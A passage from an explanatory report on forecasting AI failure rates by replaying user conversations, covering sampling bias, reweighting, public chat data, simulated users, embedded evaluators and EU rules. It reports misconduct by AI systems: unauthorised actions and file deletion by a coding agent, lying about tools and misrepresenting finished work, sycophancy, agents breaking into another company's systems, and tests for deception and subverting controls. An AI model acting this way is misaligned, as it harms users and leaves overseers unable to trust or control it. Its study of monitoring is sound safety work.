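| Codex | Long agent runs | Deleted files and other unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI employees | Deliberate attempts to test the model | Probably few that affect ordinary users |

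Leaving out Enterprise, API and Codex traffic doesn't weaken a forecast for personal ChatGPT accounts, as long as nobody applies it to everything the model does. But the sample also leaves out Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files, which are part of the service whose failures the researchers wanted to predict. Daniel's conversation, for example, would have been excluded if he had attached a photo of the opening hours on the pharmacy's door.

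The check after release can't reveal the gap, because the researchers filter the live conversations in the same way. Suppose the filters remove 10% of messages, and the model fails on 200 per 100,000 of those and 50 per 100,000 of the rest. The true rate is 65 per 100,000 (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 200), but the forecast and the live figure will both be 50. The paper doesn't give the share of traffic that its filters removed, so readers can't work out how far its rates might be off.

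*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) excluded users under 18, people who weren't logged in, deleted conversations and banned accounts from its sample of about 1.1 million conversations. These exclusions are sensible for a study of ordinary use, but a replay that left out banned accounts would miss many of the people who tried hardest to misuse the old model, some of whom will open new accounts and use the new one.

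### How the missing users differ

A developer that respects an opt-out can't study the conversations of people who chose it, so there is little direct evidence about them. The closest comparison comes from medicine. *REPRESENT*, a study of more than 40,000 Swiss hospital patients, found that the 36% who agreed to let their records be reused were older and better off than the others, and more likely to speak the dominant language. They were also more likely to have cancer and less likely to have dementia or a drug problem.

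Those patients had to opt in, whereas OpenAI's setting is on by default. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes an angina study that tested both approaches. 38% of people came to the clinic under opt-in and 50% under opt-out, and the opt-out group was in poorer health. A default can therefore keep people in a sample who would not have volunteered. But *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a systematic review of research with health records, found only two studies that used an opt-out, too few to establish who opts out.

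Users also have to know that their chats may be used for training before they can decide to opt out. CyberInsider reports a survey in which 53% of respondents didn't know this or weren't sure. The survey was by DuckDuckGo, a search company that markets itself on privacy. People who opt out are therefore probably better informed than average, and may include many who handle confidential information at work, such as lawyers and doctors. If so, the sample contains too few questions about clients' contracts and patients' symptoms, but this is a guess.

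There is better evidence about businesses. The June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude, compares the company's chat products with Claude Code (Anthropic, 2026). The median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single message from the user. Claude Code also averaged 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale of how much users left to the model, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people leaving more to the model on the same tasks.

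Conversation length matters for failure rates because a user who sends 13 messages can object to an invented fact in the third reply, whereas with a single message the mistake may go straight into the finished article. A failure rate measured on chats may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in business use, even where the tasks are the same.

OpenAI's sample includes speakers of less common languages, but there may be too few of them to measure low failure rates. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. The share of users who write mainly in Uzbek, Kazakh or Burmese has grown fastest, and each language has at least a million active users. If Burmese speakers sent one message in 1,000, a uniform sample of 200,000 messages would contain about 200 of theirs. By the rule of three, finding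 no failures in those 200 would exclude only failure rates above about 1,500 per 100,000. The graders may also miss more failures in Burmese than in English.

A sample drawn by country can still miss important conversations if it leaves out some of the languages people use there. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a different study with the same main title, examined 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Conversations that combined a practical request with a personal disclosure grew to a fifth or more of use over three years, and they were less likely to be in the country's dominant language. A developer who tested only on English conversations from Nigeria would probably miss many of those in which a bad reply could do the most harm.

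### When the mix of uses changes

Even a sample that includes everyone becomes out of date. Suppose a model fails on 400 of every 100,000 agent tasks and on 20 of every 100,000 chats. Agent tasks make up 5% of the traffic when the developer draws the prefixes, and 20% after the release:

| | From agent tasks | From chats | Overall failure rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix (5% agent tasks) | 0.05 × 400 = 20 | 0.95 × 20 = 19 | 39 |
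| New mix (20% agent tasks) | 0.20 × 400 = 80 | 0.80 × 20 = 16 | 96 |
| New mix, with a model that fails half as often at both | 0.20 × 200 = 40 | 0.80 × 10 = 8 | 48 |

The overall rate rises from 39 to 96 with no change in the model. A replay that measured both kinds of use perfectly would still give a forecast of 39, too low by a factor of about 2.5. In the last row, the model is twice as reliable at everything, but the overall rate in service is still higher than before, so anyone who saw only the overall rates would conclude that the new model was worse.

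Usage can change nearly this much within a year. Chatterji and colleagues found that between July 2024 and July 2025 writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages, while searches for information rose from 14% to 24%. Technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% to about 5%, perhaps because programmers had moved to coding agents and the API. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% between June 2024 and June 2025. Most of that rise came from existing users asking for different things, so a developer can't predict such shifts just by counting new accounts.

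Karnam and colleagues found that more of their participants came to treat ChatGPT as a companion, and that companionship conversations grew longer. When a developer samples individual messages, both trends increase the share of sampled messages that come from these conversations.

### Adjusting the forecast to a new mix

If the developer can estimate the new mix, it can correct the forecast by reweighting. Let *rₖ* be the candidate model's failure rate on use of kind *k* in the replay, and *vₖ* the share of that kind expected after release. The adjusted forecast is

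sum of *vₖ* × *rₖ* over all kinds of use

Equivalently, each prefix of kind *k* gets the weight *vₖ* / *uₖ*, where *uₖ* is that kind's share of the sample. In the example, each agent task has a weight of 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 and each chat has a weight of 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. These weights correct for a change in what users do, unlike the Horvitz-Thompson weights used for stratified samples, which correct for the developer's choice of records.

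The method works only for kinds of use already in the sample. If *uₖ* is zero, the weight formula divides by zero, and the developer has no replies to calculate *rₖ* from. The failure rate within each kind also has to stay the same. If the early agent tasks came from programmers fixing small faults and the later ones from office workers reorganising their files, giving the early tasks four times the weight won't predict how often the model fails on the later ones.

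Reweighting also increases the effect of chance. A uniform sample of 200,000 prefixes would include 10,000 agent tasks with about 40 failures. The unadjusted rate of 39 has a standard error of about 4. The adjusted rate of 96 has a standard error of about 13, nearly all of it because the sample has so few agent failures. A developer who expects agent tasks to grow can instead replay 100,000 prefixes of each kind, which reduces the adjusted rate's standard error to about 5.

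Dividing conversations into narrower kinds of use makes it more plausible that each kind's failure rate will stay the same, but leaves fewer prefixes in each. Broad categories can hide changes in what people use the system for. In the four-country study, people used ChatGPT for religion, health and earning money online, which standard lists of topics put into generic categories. If a developer gives everything under "practical guidance" the same weight, a shift from tutoring to medical questions won't change the forecast.

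The developer still has to guess the new shares, and it is risky to base that guess on another company's figures. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and of WildChat, and found that conversations became about 1.5 times as long on Copilot but slightly shorter on WildChat. A more cautious approach is to publish a forecast for each of several mixes, such as a forecast of 39 if agent tasks stay at 5% and 96 if they reach 20%. After the release, the developer can put the actual shares into the formula. Any remaining error then comes from the rates within each kind of use, from the replay setting or from chance.

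### A long window or a recent one

Williams and colleagues also compared how much failure rates varied from week to week under one model with how much they changed from one model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments, but the largest changes occurred when a new model replaced the old one.

The researchers warn that OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during each deployment. More recent prefixes would help if users had started to ask different things. If OpenAI had changed the system prompt instead, the solution would be to run the replay with the current prompt, and the age of the prefixes would matter much less.

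Chance probably adds to the weekly variation too. The study had about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5's 14 weeks. If the weekly rates came from those, each week had about 14,000 conversations. At that size, a failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear once or twice in a typical week and not at all in about a quarter of weeks. Rates based on so few cases will vary a lot even if neither the users nor the product changes.

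For the main forecasts, Williams and colleagues used long windows, which cover more kinds of use and depend less on the season. They later concluded that the most recent data might have been better. The prefixes for the GPT-5.4 forecast came from a period that included the Christmas holidays, and the live check covered two ordinary weeks in March.

The earlier failure rates show what a long window costs when use is changing steadily. Suppose agent tasks grow by one percentage point a week, from 5% to 16% over 12 weeks, and the developer measures the live rate four weeks later:

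| Source of the prefixes | Average share of agent tasks | Failure rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 weeks | 10.5% | 60 |
| The last two weeks | 15.5% | 79 |
| Live traffic four weeks later | 20% | 96 |

The recent window removes about half of the error. The rest comes from growth after the sample ends, which the developer can only extrapolate.

A short window can also fall in an unusual period. Anthropic found that personal use of Claude rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, so a window should consist of whole weeks. Other patterns are seasonal. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and fell sharply on 16 April. Prefixes from the first half of April would contain too many tax questions for a model released in May.

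Students' use follows the academic year. The March edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes the change partly to winter breaks in some countries and partly to an influx of casual users. The students will return after the break, but the casual users may stay, so a developer should treat the two changes differently when estimating the next month's mix of conversations.

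A large service can get enough data from a short window. ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so a single day would provide far more than 200,000 prefixes. A developer of that size can take most of its prefixes from the last few whole weeks, use older records to estimate seasonal changes, and reweight the sample accordingly. A company with a few hundred customers may need months of records to observe a handful of failures.

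### Prompts that no old log contains

Recent data and reweighting don't help with a use that doesn't exist yet. After ChatGPT gained new image-generation abilities in late March 2025, the share of messages about images and other media jumped in April. A developer who replayed conversations from February would have found few requests to put a friend's face into a film poster, and would have learned little about how often the new system produced a humiliating picture of a real person. Another image release followed in April 2026, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that messages about images and other media have since reached 7.8% of the total. The filter for attached files would also exclude conversations that begin with an uploaded picture.

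New tools have the same effect. Before a chatbot can open a user's email, hardly anyone asks it to cancel a subscription and delete the receipts. The few who do get a refusal or a list of instructions, so a candidate model that continues one of these conversations takes over just after the old model has said the task is impossible. Williams and colleagues caution that they haven't shown the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Users also adapt to the way a model answers, even when it has no new features.

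The first realistic prompts for a new capability have to come from people who can use it. A developer can give it to employees or a small group of customers, record what they ask, and add those conversations to the replay before a general release. Early use may still differ from later use, because many people try a new feature once out of curiosity. Chatterji and colleagues found that the surge in image requests subsided after April 2025, although their share stayed higher than before the release.

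## What outside evaluators can test without private logs

The corrections for a changing mix of uses all require the developer's logs, which university researchers, charities and government testers usually can't get. Users gave their conversations to one company under that company's terms, and sharing them would expose medical questions and confidential work to more people. Developers also treat detailed usage records as commercially sensitive. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* studied Bing Copilot conversations that could not be released, so it repeated the analysis on a public collection that others could check.

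Governments are in much the same position. The UK AI Security Institute based its realistic coding tests on logs of its own staff's work. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and model access from a developer to check compliance, but this doesn't give testers a regular supply of conversations. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4. Testers with early access can run their own prompts before release, but they don't know how often users send similar ones.

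### WildChat's users and their consent

An outsider can replay public conversations instead. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million of them for *WildChat*. From April 2023 to May 2024 they ran two free chatbots, one using GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Users didn't need an account, but before they could type a message they had to accept two screens. The first explained what the researchers would collect and that they might publish it, and the second asked users to confirm that they agreed to publication. This is much more explicit permission than a setting that is on by default.

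The researchers used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details. They published each user's country, state and scrambled internet address. They acknowledge that someone could use these addresses and browser details to link conversations from the same person.

The offer attracted an unusual group. Zhao and colleagues expect that many users worked in IT or came from the Reddit forums where people had shared the link, and that anonymity led people to make requests they would avoid on a service that requires registration. Two automatic classifiers together flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic, and most of the flagged messages were sexual. A group of 211 users sent one prompt for extracting pornography from the chatbot 3,903 times. About 16% of users were in Russia and 10% in China, two countries where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. In 62% of a sample of English conversations,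 users asked for creative writing or help with writing. OpenAI's study put writing at 24% of ChatGPT messages in July 2025, although the two studies define the category differently.

### How well WildChat predicts failures in ChatGPT

Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply. They graded the new replies and used the failure rates to forecast those in live ChatGPT conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If the live rate of a failure were 40 per 100,000, a forecast off by a factor of 1.75 would be 23 or 70, and one off by a factor of 2.44 would be 16 or 98.

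Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would have the lower failure rate were also right 63.9% of the time. That is better than guessing, but still wrong in more than a third of cases. An outsider could use WildChat to separate common failures from rare ones, but should be wary of claiming that a new model is safer than the last based on one comparison.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post on OpenAI's alignment blog, also covers GPT-5 and the older o3 model. It reports that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. For a failure with a live rate of 20 per 100,000, that range runs from about 2 to 220 per 100,000.

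Their most encouraging result concerns calculator hacking, a form of browser misuse. GPT-5.1 did this about as often on WildChat prompts as in live use, even though people had written those prompts two years earlier for models without a browser. Old conversations can therefore reveal a failure that is new to the candidate model.

They are less useful for failures that depend on tools. The chatbots in WildChat had no web search, so the dataset contains no conversation like Daniel's, in which the model had already found a page and could misreport it. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories as closely tied to agents' work, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. They found errors about 37 times as large in those categories as in the others.

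The 37-fold figure appears to conflict with another number in the post. A perfect forecast has an error of 1, so errors 37 times as large should average at least 37, but the post gives a mean of 3.6 for all eight categories of misaligned behaviour, which include these six. Both numbers can be right only if the post averages them differently, and a few extreme cases probably account for most of the 37. A separate likelihood-based measure also showed significantly larger errors for the six, so the weakness is not in doubt. All these comparisons use live ChatGPT conversations, so they don't show how well WildChat would predict failures in a coding agent such as Codex.

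### Grading without the chain of thought

Outsiders usually can't see a model's raw chain of thought, so both publications repeated the test with graders that saw only the replies and tool calls. They give different average errors for misaligned behaviour:

| | With chain of thought | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Sheahan and Carroll | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences to the additional models in their analysis. Slight differences between the two lists of failure categories may also contribute. The average loss is modest in both publications, and in the paper the difference was not statistically significant.

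Without the chain of thought, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which the average does not show. Graders need the model's reasoning to identify both concealed uncertainty and fabricated facts, so an outsider's estimate for either category partly measures something else, such as how often the model is wrong.

OpenAI ran the models with ChatGPT's full safety system, but most outsiders would use the API, without ChatGPT's system prompt and filters. They would also have to write and validate their own graders. For both reasons, their errors would probably exceed 2.44.

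If developers published live failure rates for each model, outsiders could start from those instead. In the rates that Williams and colleagues published, a forecast that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 was off by a factor of about 1.8 on average (the geometric mean over 20 categories). That error is smaller than the average for the WildChat forecasts over three models, and the forecast requires no computing. However, this method can't warn of a change in failure rates, and outsiders have to trust the developer's figures. Reweighting the WildChat data, for example by giving its many writing requests less weight, might also improve those forecasts, but it can't supply the missing agent tasks.

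### Comparing models from different companies

Companies can't test each other's models on private conversations, but anyone can run WildChat prompts on any model with an API. Sheahan and Carroll gave the same 10,000 prompts to 15 models from four companies. They dropped OpenAI's failure categories because the companies' rules about acceptable content differ, and instead prompted GPT-5.4 to flag any behaviour in each reply that it judged misaligned.

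Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented situations. In Petri, one model simulates the user and the tools over many messages to try to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to oversight, and another model scores the transcript. They took the Petri results from a chart in a January 2026 essay by Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Some points on the chart had no labels, so they inferred those models' names from the release dates.

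Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs had the same order in both. The rank correlation was 0.973. Together, these figures imply that moving one model two places would make the rankings identical.

Such close agreement is surprising, because short, everyday requests should reveal little about whether a model would deceive its overseers. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is correct. WildChat may measure a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that carries over to high-stakes situations. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failures, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals. In that case, both methods measure general quality, and neither ranking reveals much about rare, serious misbehaviour.

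The second explanation assumes less, and release dates make it more plausible. Newer models tend to do better on both measures, so two tests of quite different things could produce similar rankings. Researchers could check this by ranking models of about the same age only on Petri's most serious behaviours. If WildChat still predicted the order, that would support the first explanation.

The choice of judge is another weakness. GPT-5.4 wasn't told which model wrote each reply, but OpenAI trains its models on similar rules, so GPT-5.4 may rate other OpenAI models' replies as more acceptable. Sheahan and Carroll compare this to marking one's own homework. They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and may share the bias. Using a judge from each of the four companies would be a better check.

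### Newer conversations and borrowed graders

A newer edition, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025, which should make it a better substitute for data on current use. But the later months, which evaluators most need, are the least reliable because they contain huge, unexplained spikes in daily conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* therefore used only the conversations from before September 2024.

Prompts in a public collection can also leak into training data. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on WildChat to show that it was useful for training, so regulators could not safely adopt a fixed set of its prompts as a standard audit.

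Many researchers study the old replies in WildChat without replaying the conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analysed 100,000 English transcripts, after excluding immediate refusals and conversations marked as explicit or as attempts to defeat the safety training. Work like this can suggest failure categories to look for, but the replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so an evaluator has to generate new ones to learn about a new model.

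Donated histories are closer to real use, because they come from the actual product and can include recent conversations that involve tools. But the 138,000 conversations that Karnam and colleagues collected came from only 300 people, an average of 460 each. If evaluators used one reply from each conversation, and replies to the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be about 24 and the collection would be equivalent to about 5,800 independent replies. More donors would help far more than longer histories. Donors would also have to agree to let evaluators send their messages to the companies whose models are being tested.

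Alternatively, an outside evaluator could write grading instructions for detecting a failure, and the developer could run them on replayed and live conversations and share only the counts. The nearest existing example is Anthropic's programme for outside research on Claude conversations, in which three groups submitted questions and received summaries. When a failure is rare, false alarms can distort the counts, so someone with access to the conversations would still have to read the flagged replies. The evaluator would also have to trust the developer to draw the sample fairly.

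### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company could check the sample and read the flagged replies themselves. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access to its internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data remains off limits, so even the broadest access so far excludes the conversations that an evaluator would need for a replay.

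OpenAI named its first four evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of the arrangements at the two companies show how much the terms vary:

| Evaluator | Staff and time | What they examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
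| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or controls during training, evaluations and internal use | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team for six weeks from early December 2026 | How well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception and similar behaviour | No results on internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions |

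The details about Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The paper's study of internal use comes closest to examining field data because OpenAI's employees are also users, although their work differs from customers' work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to raw chains of thought and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. If OpenAI includes deployment simulation among the evaluations Transluce reviews, Transluce could examine how the company draws samples and grades replies. Transluce will report which requests for further access OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

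METR will also assess alignment and monitoring at OpenAI, and the fourth evaluator, Goodfire, will analyse models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive model versions, source code, training and evaluation data, and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Evaluation data could include de-identified user conversations, but OpenAI doesn't promise access to live traffic.

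Critics say these terms fall well short of what OpenAI promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are very narrow and that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce states that its access is not "employee-like". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that OpenAI has not met its promise but welcomes the choice of credible evaluators and worthwhile investigations. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

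An evaluator's independence also depends on its funding. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, Accenture, for its work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

Evaluators with more access would still need automated graders. When METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators with access to millions of user conversations would have the same difficulty and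 need time to validate their graders.

### What EU law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Providers must follow a written plan, collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and use the results to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit. A general chatbot is not normally classed as high-risk, so Article 72 does not cover most of the conversations discussed here.

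The duty takes practical effect when the Act's rules for high-risk systems begin to apply. The EU postponed those rules in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

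Article 9 of the Act comes closest to linking field data with testing. It requires providers to use the monitoring data when they reassess a system's risks, and to test the system before release. But the provider chooses the tests, so a company that sells recruitment software could analyse complaints from rejected applicants, update its risk assessment and then test the next version entirely on invented applications.

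In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers can follow it to show that they meet the Act's separate duties for these models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to gather information about a model's abilities, behaviour and effects after release, and to use it to judge whether the risks remain acceptable and whether they need to update their report to the EU's AI Office. The code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find faults, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy.

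The code commits signatories to giving some independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the chain of thought if there is one. These evaluators could grade concealed uncertainty and fabricated facts much as OpenAI does, but they would have to find their own conversations to replay, because neither Article 72 nor the code gives outsiders a right to the logs. Article 72 and the code also don't require developers to use field data when testing their next model.

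## Users who adapt to the model, and models tuned on their feedback

Even complete logs don't show how users would have responded to a model they had never used. If Daniel had received the candidate model's invented Sunday hours, he might have asked it to check, or gone to the pharmacy, found it shut and come back to complain. His recorded thanks was a response to a different answer, so the replay stops after one new reply.

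### What builds up over a conversation

Williams and colleagues call their method a "single-turn approximation" and acknowledge that it may miss how users and a model adapt to each other. In preliminary experiments, they found that simulating more turns didn't improve the estimates. That is plausible for most of the failures they count, such as a false claim about a tool or a hateful joke, because each occurs within one reply. The finding is weaker evidence about harms that develop slowly. If those experiments used the main study's graders, which label only the last reply, extra turns would have revealed little about a harm spread over many replies that each look acceptable.

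Emotional reliance on a chatbot is one such harm. A single warm reply does a lonely person no damage, but that person may talk to the model every night for months and stop calling friends. A model can also reinforce a delusion by agreeing with slightly more of it each time, or refuse a dangerous request four times and comply on the fifth.

Replay has a further difficulty with these cases, because the old model wrote the earlier replies in each prefix. Suppose the candidate endorses a user's false belief in 1% of replies if it has not yet done so in that conversation, and in 30% once it has. If the old model almost never endorsed such beliefs, nearly every prefix is free of them, and the replay gives a rate of 1%. In live use, the candidate continues from its own earlier replies. Its rate at reply *t* is

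0.01 × 0.99^(*t* − 1) + 0.30 × (1 − 0.99^(*t* − 1))

which reaches about 3.5% by the tenth reply and averages 2.3% over a conversation of ten. The forecast is too low by more than half, although the replay measured each reply correctly.

The prefix shift measured for GPT-5.4, a factor of about 2.5 at most, gives a rough idea of how large such errors can be. The shift includes the effects of both the model's own earlier replies and anything users had learned about the model. But the live conversations came from the second and third weeks after release, too early to capture any attachment that grows over months.

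The forecast for emotional reliance was among the worst for forbidden content in GPT-5.4. The forecast rate was 10.6 per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 32.1, about three times as high. The change in conversations cannot account for all of an error that large, so the replay setting must have contributed a factor of at least 1.2. It is unknown how much of the rest came from users growing attached to the new model.

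### Simulated users

A developer who wants to test longer conversations can have another model play the user. This simulated user gets a goal, some background and the conversation so far, and writes the next message. The candidate replies, and the two continue until they finish the task or reach a limit. The simulated user needs information that the candidate lacks, such as the purpose of a letter it requests, so that the two have something to discuss.

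A model told only to play a user is unconvincing. Developers train models to be assistants, so its messages are too long, too polite and too complete. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this with profiles of real people. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 paid workers solved maths problems or wrote documents with the help of nine models. From each conversation, GPT-4o extracted a profile of what the person understood or wanted and of more than 25 habits, such as how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. A simulator then used the profile to play that person in a conversation with the same assistant.

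The researchers sorted the conversations into 27 groups, by assistant and by difficulty or document type, and compared the ratings from simulated conversations with those from the workers. Profiles raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. The simulation cost less than 3% as much as the human study.

A developer could extract the same kind of profile from each recorded conversation before replaying it, but the profile would be a compact description of a real person, so it would need as much protection as the prefix. One simulated continuation per prefix may also be too few. In 12 of 34 cases where two people took the same maths problem to the same assistant, only one reached the right answer.

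The correlations show that simulated users rank assistants roughly as people do. A forecast must also predict how well assistants will score, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of an airline and a shop, with a model normally playing the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the same customers in 165 tasks, with the same agent, and compared them with 31 simulators.

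The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its failure rate was therefore 36.4% with people but 22.2% with the most lenient simulator, an underestimate by a factor of 1.6.

Zhou and colleagues say the simulators create an "easy mode" for the agent. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulated customers tended to give a name, an email address and an order number at once, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return. People also blamed the agent more often, whereas several simulators changed their approach and carried on.

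More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. The researchers' index combines behaviour, task results and ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on it, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Four models trained to imitate users or humanlike conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The researchers also wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about people. On 50 tasks, the prompt made some of the model's habits more realistic, but its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

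The participants, mostly English-speaking Americans, were paid to play a part, and none of them had really missed a flight. Real customers may be even less patient. The results also come from customer service and may not carry over to coding or to conversations about someone's private life.

Excessive politeness in simulated users is a serious fault for safety testing, because a simulated user who accepts the first refusal will never reveal that the model gives in to the fifth demand. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. A developer with logs can also have the simulator answer the old model's replies and compare its answers with what real users wrote next, counting, for example, how much less often the simulated users object.

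### Trying the new model on some of the users

The most direct way to see how people react is an A/B test, in which the developer gives the new model to a small random group of users while the others keep the old one. Both groups write during the same weeks, so holidays and news affect them equally, and any difference larger than chance comes from the model. Some users already have the new model during the test, so this isn't strictly a pre-release test, and those users bear the risk if the model is harmful.

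According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company runs these tests after its safety checks. It compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies shown side by side, and how people use the product.

A developer can also run its graders on both groups' conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports such a measurement for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the faster of the main GPT-5 models. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The improvement carried over to live conversations, though the close match between the percentages may be partly luck, since a score and a share of replies are different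 quantities.

A small test reveals little about rare failures, and a test of a week or two can't show what people will do once they are used to the model.

### When the model changes what people ask

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this feedback mathematically. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

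Let θ stand for the model, and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results when the model is in use. The loss ℓ(*Z*; θ) measures how badly the model does on an item *Z*. What matters after release is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*Z*; θ) over *Z* drawn from *D*(θ)

The model appears in both the loss and the source of the data. If *Z* is a conversation prefix and the loss is the chance that the next reply fails, PR is the live failure rate. Replay applies the new model's loss to data from *D*(θ_old), so even a perfect replay setting leaves an error if the new model leads users to have different conversations.

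Developers usually respond to such changes by updating the model on the latest data. Each update chooses

θ_next = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(*Z*; θ) over *Z* drawn from *D*(θ_current)

A stable point is a model that is already the best choice for the data it produces, so another update returns the same model.

Suppose a developer gives spreadsheet tasks a share of its attention equal to their share *s* of the last sample of messages. Some users will bring spreadsheets however poor the model is, and others come because it has improved, so that the next share is 0.05 + 0.6*s*. At a stable point the share no longer changes:

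*s* = 0.05 + 0.6*s*, so *s* = 0.05 / 0.4 = 12.5%

Each update removes 40% of the remaining distance to that point, wherever the share started. With a coefficient of 1.1 instead of 0.6, the growth feeds itself:

| Updates | Coefficient 0.6, from 5% | Coefficient 0.6, from 30% | Coefficient 1.1, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 23.0% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 18.8% | 16.6% |
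| 3 | 10.9% | 16.3% | 23.2% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 12.6% | 92.7% |

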